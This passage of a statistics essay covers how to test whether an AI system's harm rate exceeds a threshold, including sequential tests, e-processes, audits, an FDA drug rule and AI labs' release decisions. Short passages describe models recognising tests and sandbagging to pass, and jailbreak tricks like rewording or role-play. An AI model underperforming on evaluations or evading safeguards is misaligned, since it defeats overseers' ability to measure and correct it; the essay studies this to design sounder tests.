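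Another option is to acknowledge that the test omits part of real use. If it represents 95% of real use faithfully and omits the other 5%, the harm rate in use could be as high as 5% plus 95% of the tested rate. No result on the test prompts could then show that the rate in use is below 1%.

A test that is milder than real use makes it more likely that a system will be wrongly cleared, and makes a harm rate above the threshold harder to detect. A harsher test has the opposite effect. If every test prompt asks for help with a crime, a harm rate of 3% may be far above the rate in ordinary use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is. They calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

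Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used suite, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either is representative of ordinary use.

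This comparison has limits, most of which Kaur acknowledges. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, and benchmarks of harmful requests are supposed to look different from those. The benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Requests with similar wording can also have different harm rates. The comparison shows that the link to ordinary use needs an argument, but not how large C should be.

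Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly report the share of passes and failures, often presenting it as a probability of harm. They suggest borrowing safety factors from engineering. A developer would multiply the measured failure rate by such a factor before comparing it with a limit. C is a safety factor of this kind. Someone still has to justify its value, but readers can challenge a stated factor of 10 more easily than the factor of 1 that is implied when none is stated.

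### Weak attempts and models that recognise a test

A test can use realistic topics and still miss harm that a determined user would draw out. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks use isolated, single-turn exchanges, and that 81% look only for risks their designers already knew about. A real attacker can keep trying after a refusal. Kaur points to published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. A model may therefore have learned to refuse only particular wordings of a harmful request.

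Weak attempts, like a judge that misses harms, make the test for excess less sensitive and the test for clearance too easy to pass. They do not cause false alarms, because a harm that appears under weak pressure is still a harm.

A model that recognises a test can cause the same errors. Kaur cites 2025 work by van der Weij and colleagues, which found that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations ("sandbagging"). Suppose a model has a harm rate of 2% in use, but recognises 75% of the test prompts as tests and does no harm on those. Its harm rate in the test is then 0.5%, so it passes the test for clearance 44% of the time instead of under 0.01%. The test for excess, which would catch a 2% rate 85% of the time, almost never catches this model.

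If the evaluator knew that the model recognised at most 75% of the prompts, a stricter threshold would solve the problem. To clear the model at 1%, the evaluator would have to show a test rate below 0.25%, which takes 1,197 harmless trials. But if the model might recognise every prompt, no number of trials is enough. Kaur describes this as a bottleneck. If the model makes a single decision to behave well because it is being tested, all the trials reflect that decision, and more trials add almost no information about how the model behaves outside the test.

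Prompts taken from real conversations are probably harder to recognise as tests than benchmark prompts, but the evaluator still needs evidence that the model treats them as real. Kaur warns that if the evaluator calibrates the test on a model known to be dangerous, and the model under evaluation is better at recognising tests than that model, a clean result will look more convincing than it is.

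## Looking at results early and testing many kinds of harm

The error rates so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance, looks at the count once and tests for one kind of harm. Most evaluators instead watch the results come in, stop when the answer seems clear, run more trials when it doesn't, and test for many harms at once. They can still control the error rates this way, but they need different tests.

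### How repeated looks raise the error rate

In the running example, the test for excess has a 4.8% chance of wrongly rejecting a system whose harm rate is exactly at the 1% threshold. Suppose the evaluator also looks after 500 trials and stops if there are already at least 10 harms, which is the correct cut-off for a single 500-trial test. The chance of a false alarm at either look then rises to 6.3%.

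Checking after every trial is much worse. One harm in the first five trials is enough to reject at the 5% level, as are two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. A system at the threshold meets at least one of these conditions 10.9% of the time, before the evaluator has run a tenth of the planned trials.

Medical statisticians have known for decades that repeated, unadjusted looks at the data raise the error rate. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's finding that ten such looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. In a simulation with 100 looks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found an error rate of 37.6%. If the sample size has no limit, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), so an evaluator who keeps testing long enough will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.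 In the same paper's simulations, waiting until a sample-size calculator indicated that there were enough data still more than doubled the intended error rate.

Researchers who add trials after seeing their results often don't intend to mislead anyone. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) discusses robot experiments, where researchers can run perhaps 10 or 50 trials and may add a few more when the result is unclear. It warns that this can amount to inadvertent p-hacking.

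The null hypothesis determines who is harmed by extra looks at the results. In a test for excess, extra looks make an evaluator more likely to conclude that an acceptable system exceeds the threshold. In a test for clearance, they favor the developer by making a false clearance more likely. The developer who kept switching to larger plans after each failure, for example, raised that chance to 10.7%.

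An evaluator who can schedule the looks in advance can correct for them by using a stricter significance level at each one. McPherson calculated that ten looks at 1.07% each keep the overall error rate at 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data. These group-sequential designs work well in clinical trials, but they don't help an evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any moment.

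### Wald's sequential test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). After every trial, the test updates a likelihood ratio comparing two hypothesized rates, and it stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit.

Suppose a developer wants to clear a system whose true harm rate is 0.5%, against the 1% threshold. The likelihood ratio of 0.5% against 1% starts at 1, each harm halves it, and each harmless trial raises it slightly. For a 5% chance of false clearance and 80% power, Wald's limits are:

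- Clear the system when the ratio reaches 80%/5%, or 16.
- Stop without clearing it when the ratio falls to 20%/95%, or about 0.21.

The smallest fixed plan with these error rates needs 1,941 trials. By Wald's approximations, the SPRT needs about 1,230 on average if the true rate is 0.5%, which is 37% fewer, and about 690 if the true rate is 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly report that testing for dangerous capabilities takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

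Wald and Wolfowitz proved that when testing two simple hypotheses, such as these two harm rates, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, whichever hypothesis is true. But an individual run can take many more than 1,941 trials, so a developer with a fixed budget may run out of money before reaching either limit.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

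The SPRT requires the evaluator to continue until the ratio reaches a limit. More recent methods let the evaluator stop for any reason, such as lack of money. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

For a test for excess, the evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each trial that it will end in harm. Let y be 1 for a harm and 0 for a harmless outcome. After the trial, the wealth is multiplied by:

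1 + λ(y − p0)

The size of the bet, λ, must lie between 0 and 1/p0, so that the wealth never becomes negative. If the harm rate is p, the average of y is p, and the expected factor is:

1 + λ(p − p0)

At p0 the expected factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate p it is at most 1, because λ ≥ 0 and p − p0 < 0. The calculation at the boundary therefore covers the whole composite null hypothesis, as it did for the fixed-size test. Requiring λ ≥ 0 makes the test one-sided, since a negative λ would be a bet on harmless outcomes and would tend to make money at rates below p0.

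If the null hypothesis is true, the evaluator's bets are all fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. This holds even if the evaluator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, those runs alone would bring the average final wealth above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however many trials there are. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It allows the evaluator to check the wealth after every trial and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level the first time it reaches 20.

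The wealth is an e-process, a non-negative running score whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, whatever stopping rule the evaluator uses. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) dates the formal definitions for composite nulls to 2018 and 2019, though the underlying mathematics is older.

A rejection stands even if the wealth later falls. An evaluator could reject after an early run of harms and then see hundreds of harmless trials. The 5% guarantee covers such cases, but the report should give the final count as well as the verdict.

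### The evidence in a harm

To choose λ, the evaluator needs an idea of how high the harm rate might be. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that setting λ to (p1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p0)) makes the wealth equal to the likelihood ratio of p1 against p0, which the SPRT also uses. With p1 at 2% and p0 at 1%, λ is about 1.01. Each harm then doubles the wealth, and each harmless trial multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, so about 68 harmless trials cancel one harm.

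After n trials with k harms, the wealth is:

2^k × (0.98/0.99)^(n − k)

With 18 harms at trial 1,000 it is 12.3, and with 19 it is 24.8. The evaluator therefore needs 19 harms at that point to reject the null, compared with 16 in the fixed test:

| Trials so far | Harms that show excess in a test fixed at this size | Harms that bring the wealth to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 7 | 9 |
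| 500 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 48 |

The extra harms are the price of free stopping. A system with a true rate of 2% has at least 19 harms at trial 1,000 only 62% of the time, while it reaches 16 harms 85% of the time. (The real power of the betting test is somewhat above 62%, because the wealth sometimes passes 20 earlier and then falls back.)

A bad choice of λ makes the test slower but doesn't raise the error rate. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who bet on success rather than harm, the average time to reach a verdict ranged from 14.6 trials with a good bet to 403.9 with a poor one. The evaluator can also change λ after every trial, provided they set it before seeing the next result. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) studies rules that set each bet from the earlier outcomes.

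Another option is to divide the starting wealth among several bets. With four equal shares, the total reaches 20 at the latest when the best bet has multiplied its share by 80. If that bet is the one on 2%, the evaluator needs to see at most two more harms than if all the wealth had been on it. Splitting the wealth is therefore a sensible precaution for an evaluator who has no idea how bad the system is.

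### Why the past matters

The argument for Ville's inequality multiplies one expected factor by the next, so each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that has already happened. The null hypothesis must therefore limit each trial's harm rate to at most p0 given that history, which is a stronger requirement than limiting the harm rate of each trial considered alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a counterexample. Let p0 be 50% and λ be 1, and suppose a single coin toss determines the outcome of every trial. Each trial has a 50% chance of ending in harm, so the average rate is within the limit. But if the first trial ends in harm, all the others will too, and the wealth grows by half each time. After eight trials it is 25.6, so the test rejects half the time instead of 5%.

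Prompts that share a template cause a milder version of this problem, because one harm makes the next more likely. If the evaluator instead draws a new template for each trial at random from the whole population of relevant templates, earlier outcomes don't change the chance of harm.

The outcomes don't have to be independent, provided the conditional rate never exceeds p0. This is an advantage over the binomial test when the system changes during the evaluation, because the e-process remains valid as long as every version is within the limit.

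Dependence between trials can cause a clearance test to pass an unsafe system. Suppose a model causes harm on every prompt in one session out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average harm rate is 1%, but an evaluator who runs all the trials in one session will see no harm 99% of the time. No betting rule can fix this, so the evaluator has to start a new session for each trial.

### The mirror version for clearance

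To test for clearance, the evaluator bets on harmless outcomes. The factor becomes:

1 + λ(p0 − y)

Its expected value is 1 + λ(p0 − p), which equals 1 when p = p0 and is at most 1 when p is higher. The value of λ must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − p0).

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses this version to decide how much room a robot should leave for errors in its model of the world. The null hypothesis might be that the error exceeds a proposed margin at least 10% of the time. With λ at 0.5, each trial within the margin multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each trial outside it by 0.55. It takes 62 good trials in a row for the wealth to pass 20, while the zero-harm plan for the same 10% limit needs only 29.

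That difference comes from the size of the bet. With a 1% threshold, three bets compare as follows:

| Rate the evaluator bets on | Harmless trials that show clearance | Effect of one harm | Total trials needed after one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the largest bet) | 299 | Wealth falls to zero | Clearance is impossible |
| 0.1% | 332 | Wealth falls to a tenth | 587 |
| 0.5% | 595 | Wealth halves | 734 |

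The zero-harm plan is equivalent to a betting test with the largest possible bet. A smaller bet leaves the developer some wealth after a harm, so the test can validly continue, whereas switching to a larger fixed plan after a failure is not valid. If the bet is on a harm rate of 0.1%, each harm adds 255 trials to the number needed for clearance, and the chance of a false clearance stays at or below 5% however many harms occur. A fixed plan that allows one harm needs 473 trials, fewer than this betting test needs when one harm occurs, but the developer must choose it before testing starts.

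*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies clearance tests to a language model already in use. Its main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check, while engineers update the model every week. The system releases an answer only if the model is confident enough, and runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence cut-offs. It uses the most permissive cut-off whose e-process has shown an error rate below 5%. The weekly updates would invalidate a binomial test, but the e-processes remain valid because their null hypotheses concern the error rate given past data.

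They also prove that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the harm rate and the threshold in every sequential test, as it does in fixed tests, so being free to stop early doesn't make it possible to clear a borderline system with few samples.

### When free stopping is worth its price

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, argue that e-processes often lose far too much power. In a simulated test of an average, the fixed-sample test had 90% power and a typical e-process had only 44%. They report that such methods often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed-sample test's power.

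They propose a method that needs fewer observations, for evaluators who can set a maximum sample size. At each look, the evaluator calculates the chance that the planned final test will reject, assuming the null hypothesis is true for the remaining trials, and stops if this chance is high enough. In the same simulation, the method had 91% power with about 2% more observations in the longest runs, and it often stopped early.

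In the running example, the planned test rejects at 16 harms in 1,000 trials. Suppose the evaluator stops and rejects once the chance of reaching 16 is at least 96%, assuming a 1% harm rate in the remaining trials. With 15 harms by trial 679, the chance of at least one more in the remaining 321 trials is just over 96%, so the evaluator can reject then. By the same reasoning as in Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 4.8%/0.96, or 5.0%. This rule also rejects whenever the planned test would, so it loses no power.

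For a planned evaluation with a budget, this seems clearly better than an e-process. Betting is more useful when nobody has set a maximum number of trials, as in monitoring after release, or when the system might be far worse than the threshold. If the true rate is 5%, the sixteenth harm takes 320 trials on average to appear, while the bet on 2% takes on average between 120 and 148 trials to reach a wealth of 20. A larger bet would be quicker.

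### Audits that search for failures

The case for e-processes is strongest when an audit chooses each prompt based on the earlier results. A binomial test doesn't work for such an audit, because prompts chosen for their difficulty are not a sample from ordinary use. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what one can conclude from this kind of audit.

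They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's average score is below a limit. The audit then has two null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system fails somewhere.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m trials and stay on failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

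Before each trial, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws an input from it and bets that the system will fail. If every group meets the limit, no sequence of choices can make these bets profitable on average, so the auditor may choose groups on a hunch. Requiring every group to meet the limit is stricter than limiting the overall harm rate. Suppose a system causes harm on 10% of the prompts in a group that makes up 5% of use, and on no others. Its overall rate is 0.5%, which meets a 1% overall limit, but that group exceeds a 1% limit applied to each group.

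Passing is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have power above its error rate before trial m, because the auditor might still find a failure later. They also prove that the two nulls become exact opposites only if the budget grows without limit and the auditor is certain to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists. Without such an auditor, a system can pass the audit and still have a serious failure mode.

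The two tests need no multiple-testing correction. If the auditor's search really settles on a failure mode, then a failure mode exists and the model's null is false. At most one of the two nulls can therefore be true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected.

The first experiment simulated whether a model answered each of 448 graduate-level science questions correctly. The limit was 85% accuracy. Accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 92–96% in the case with no failure mode, and the other subjects stayed at 85% or above. Each setting had 100 audits, and each audit could check up to 250 answers. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the failures much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor given the failure's location in advance needed only 15 to 25 answers. When there was no failure mode, no method falsely reported one.

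The second experiment used real errors, made by a language model that extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement across the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories were below the limit of 83%. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories' accuracy, but it came to concentrate its sampling on the worst ones. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84.

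The first experiment also shows how misleading a pass can be. The auditors with fixed plans often missed the chemistry failure, and the system then frequently passed their tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that this result is mathematically correct, since the system did pass those audits, but that people could take it as evidence of robustness. Anyone who relies on a pass should therefore ask how often the same auditor finds deliberately planted failures. Both experiments also used error-rate limits of 15% to 17% and common, severe failure modes, so they provide little evidence about finding a rare harm.

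### Many kinds of harm

A release decision usually covers many categories of harm, such as cyberattacks, fraud and medical misinformation. Whether the evaluator needs to correct for the number of tests depends on the claim.

Suppose we test 20 categories of harm to see whether any exceeds its limit. If all 20 are exactly at their limits, independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so we test each category at the 0.25% level. With 1,000 trials per category and a limit of 1%, the number of harms needed to conclude that a category exceeds its limit rises from 16 to 21. The chance of detecting a given category with a true rate of 2% then falls from 85% to 44%.

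Simes' test is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and rejects if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest is at most i × 5%/20. If two categories both had p-values of 0.004, neither would meet Bonferroni's limit of 0.0025, but Simes' test would reject because the second-smallest p-value is below 2 × 5%/20 = 0.005. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) notes that Simes' test rejects whenever Bonferroni's does, but is valid only if the p-values are independent or have a suitable kind of positive dependence. A rejection also shows only that at least one category exceeds its limit, not which one.

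Berger (1980) shows in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that testing the claim that every category is below its limit requires no correction for multiple tests. In Berger's example, upholstery fabric has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each standard at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

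An unacceptable fabric misses at least one standard, so the buyer can accept it only by wrongly passing it on that standard. This happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the other tests show and however the results depend on each other. The error rate can reach the full 5% when a fabric just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test.

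Even an acceptable system is likely to fail at least one test when there are many. If each of 20 independent tests has 80% power, the system passes all of them only 1.2% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). To have an 80% chance of passing all 20, it needs a 98.9% chance of passing each one. For a system with a true rate of 0.5% in every category, that takes roughly 4,200 trials per category, compared with about 2,000 for 80% power.

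As before, a safer system needs fewer trials. If its harm rate is 0.1% in every category, a system tested with 913 trials and four permitted harms per category passes in all 20 categories about 95% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. A correction makes sense if the evaluator publishes a list of the categories that passed and wants a 95% chance that the list contains no errors. With 1,000 trials per category and all 20 harm rates exactly at the threshold, an uncorrected list would wrongly include at least one category about 44% of the time. But if the developer may release the system only when all 20 categories pass, the chance of false clearance stays below 5% without a correction, and a Bonferroni correction would make an already demanding test harder to pass.

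## How the default works in real release decisions

Critics of presuming a harm rate unacceptable expect this default to delay good products at great expense, while critics of presuming it acceptable expect weak tests to let bad products through. These predictions can be checked against records of real decisions, but few records state a threshold, an error level and a rule for inconclusive results. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for diabetes drugs, introduced in 2008 and withdrawn in 2020, specified all three.

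### A strict default for diabetes drugs

In 2007, an analysis of past trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The next year, in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the agency asked manufacturers to show that new drugs for type 2 diabetes do not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. It measured the harm by a risk ratio, the rate of events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug divided by the rate in a control group. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that ratio:

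- At 1.8 or above, the manufacturer had to collect more data before applying for approval, in a large safety trial if necessary.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified the risk, but would generally require another trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the manufacturer generally didn't need another trial.

These are two tests for clearance, with the null hypotheses "the ratio is at or above 1.8" and "the ratio is at or above 1.3". Because the interval is two-sided, each test has a significance level of 2.5%.

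The amount of evidence this takes depends on the number of cardiovascular events. If the two groups are the same size and have d events between them, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. To have a 90% chance of bringing the upper end below a limit M, a drug with no effect on risk needs:

d = 4 × [(1.96 + 1.28) / ln(M)]²

A limit of 1.8 requires 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires 611. If 2% of patients a year have an event, collecting 611 events takes about 30,500 patient-years, or roughly 10,000 patients followed for three years.

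Having two limits made the rule less harsh than it looks. With 122 events, a harmless drug has a 90% chance of getting below 1.8 but only a 30% chance of getting below 1.3, so about 60% of harmless drugs would fall between the limits and go on sale while the manufacturer ran the larger trial. Patients bore some of the risk in the meantime, because a drug that really raised cardiovascular risk by 30% would pass the first test about 44% of the time with the same number of events. It would then fail the second test at least 97.5% of the time.

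FDA also warned against relying on the upper limit of the confidence interval alone. A drug with an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 could pass the 1.8 test, but FDA said this would not be reassuring. If the estimate is 1.5 and the upper limit is below 1.8, the lower limit must be above 1.25, so the same data would show both that the ratio is below 1.8 and that it is above 1.

The European Medicines Agency issued a similar guideline in 2012 but set no risk ratio in advance, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015). This lets the regulator judge each drug on its merits, but manufacturers can't calculate beforehand how large a trial they need.

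### What the diabetes trials found

Manufacturers ran many large trials in response, and by 2020 none of the completed ones had found an increase in ischemic events, which are caused by reduced blood flow. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) reports that some found a reduction. The best-known example is the 2015 EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial of empagliflozin in about 7,000 patients. The drug cut the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 14%.

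The trials also found a harm that the risk ratio was not designed to measure. In the 2013 SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial of about 16,500 patients, saxagliptin had almost the same rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths as a placebo, so it easily met the 1.3 limit. But patients who took it were 27% more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure. When FDA's advisers reviewed the rule in 2018, they asked for cardiovascular data that went beyond events caused by clogged arteries.

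In March 2020 FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, in which it no longer asks every manufacturer to rule out a particular risk ratio. FDA's advisers had objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" and wanted FDA to require later trials only when earlier ones showed some sign of danger. When it announced the draft, FDA (2020) said manufacturers had shown that new diabetes drugs have no excess ischemic risk.

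The new approach is closer to a presumption of safety, but it requires a minimum amount of evidence. FDA asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, 1,500 patients treated for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 600 of the patients should already have cardiovascular disease. If a specific concern arises, FDA can still ask for enough events to exclude a given degree of risk. This is similar to defending the test for excess by having the evaluator set a minimum power before testing, except that FDA sets a minimum exposure instead.

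The 1.8 limit is much looser than the 1.3 limit. Suppose a trial has 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 on a control treatment, and 1% of patients a year have an event. A harmless drug would then have about a 75% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and a 22% chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. Neither limit is still in force. FDA issued their replacement as a draft for comment, which does not bind manufacturers.

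The huge trials that the strict default made companies run were useful, even though they found no excess of the harm they were designed to detect. Nobody knew in 2008 what the results would be, and FDA could relax the rule only because the trials had found no excess. Without them, the benefits of empagliflozin and the heart failure risk of saxagliptin might also have taken much longer to discover.

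A run of clean results is weaker evidence about future drugs than it seems. Even if 20 unrelated drugs had all passed, the exact upper bound on the share of new diabetes drugs that raise cardiovascular risk would be 14%. Several of the real drugs work in the same way, so together they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated drugs would.

We can't tell from the record whether the rule did more good than harm. Manufacturers may have dropped dangerous drugs because they expected them to fail, and good ones because the trials cost too much. We would need to know how many of each they dropped, but the completed trials don't include those drugs. The history shows that a strict default can work for a decade without stopping new drugs, at least where regulators can define the harm, compare its rate with that in a control group, and allow sales while the larger trial runs.

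### When Anthropic could not rule out a threshold

AI companies have mostly written their rules in terms of what a model can do, rather than how often it causes harm. Anthropic's policy, for example, required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't determine whether the model had crossed that threshold.

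The policy also covered inconclusive results. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that a model needs the stronger safeguards if it reaches the threshold or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The implied null hypothesis is therefore that the model needs them. Anthropic had rejected that hypothesis for its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution.

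It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. The outcome was therefore much like that of a diabetes drug whose upper limit was below the looser threshold of 1.8 but not the stricter one of 1.3. Both products went on sale with extra conditions.

The default was much less burdensome here than when the choice is between releasing a system and withholding it. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and require a moderate amount of extra computing, but most users could carry on as before. The company also kept the right to remove the classifiers if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

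This is a good reason to look for a third option before arguing about defaults. A developer with 9 harms in 1,000 trials might also be able to release the system to a smaller group or add a filter. But the value of that option depends on how well the safeguard works. Anthropic's testers had already found a few potentially effective ways around the classifiers, which the company said it could fix. In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and gave one category of chemical and biological risk a worse rating as a result.

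Anthropic's announcement gave no harm rate, no error level and no measure of how far below the threshold is "sufficiently far". Without these, nobody outside the company can work out how often the rule would clear a model that is over the threshold. The presumption was cautious, but the company decided how much evidence was enough to overturn it.

### Other rules for inconclusive results

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and applied the matching safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold for that level.

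Google's framework relies on warning levels set below its critical thresholds to give notice before a model becomes dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains why it is hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The thresholds can be abstract. For example, evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. They also can't test constantly, and a model may improve between rounds.

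A warning level works like a stricter threshold in a harm-rate test. If the limit is 1% and the evaluator acts at 0.5%, the gap allows for a rising harm rate and for tests that underestimate it. But the evaluator needs to justify the size of the gap, and for an abstract capability the gap has no obvious unit of measurement.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks that poor results on capability tests are a good argument for the safety of a weak model, but that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. Similarly, showing that a harm rate is below its threshold takes far more trials when the rate is close to it. A developer who runs the same set of tests on each new model is therefore relying on evidence that gets weaker as models approach the threshold, where it matters more.

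The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, roughly those that could do large-scale damage, are acceptable, with a safety margin for the limitations of their evaluations. Under the code, a risk therefore counts as unacceptable until the developer shows otherwise. However, each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code sets no common harm rate or error level.

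| Rule or decision | What happens if results are inconclusive | Limit and error level | Who pays for the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs, 2008 | More data before approval, or approval with another trial | 1.8 and 1.3, each at 2.5% | Manufacturers, and patients while the second trial runs |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Release with stronger safeguards | None in numbers | Anthropic, and users with blocked requests |
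| EU code of practice, 2025 | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable | Left to the developer | The developer |

### When ruling out gets harder

Anthropic's default became harder to apply as its models improved. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

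Anthropic has since written broader risk reports. The main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, are in words rather than numbers. For example, it is "unlikely" that the models have strong hidden capabilities, expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is "low", and some kinds of catastrophic harm are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can't check such claims the way they could check "below 1% with 95% confidence". The company also changed two of its thresholds between this report and the previous one, including the one for automating AI research. It may have had good reasons, but the changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a verdict changed because of the model or the threshold.

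*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to be very informative. A saturated test has almost no power to distinguish a model just below a threshold from one well above it.

Critics say that the default has weakened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

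FDA and Anthropic both moved away from a strict rule, but for nearly opposite reasons. FDA did so after many trials had shown that the drugs were below the limit. Anthropic did so as its evaluations were getting worse at showing that its models were below the limit for them. Flexibility may still be the right choice if competitors would otherwise release worse models first, as people at Anthropic might argue. But that is an argument about competition, and the inconclusive results are still not evidence that the models are safe.

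Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

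These findings are compatible. In the same way, 9 harms in 1,000 trials suggest that the rate is below 1%, but 9 is too many to show that it is. Quoting only the best guess from METR's review makes the models sound safer than the review found them to be, while quoting only "far from adequate" leaves out that the reviewers agreed with the conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

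A second review, published in November, covered the risk from automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That would have been enough to trigger the stronger precautions under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, but not under a rule that requires a demonstrated crossing. As with the two evaluators who saw 9 harms, the same evidence supports opposite decisions, but here readers have no count to which they could apply their own standard.

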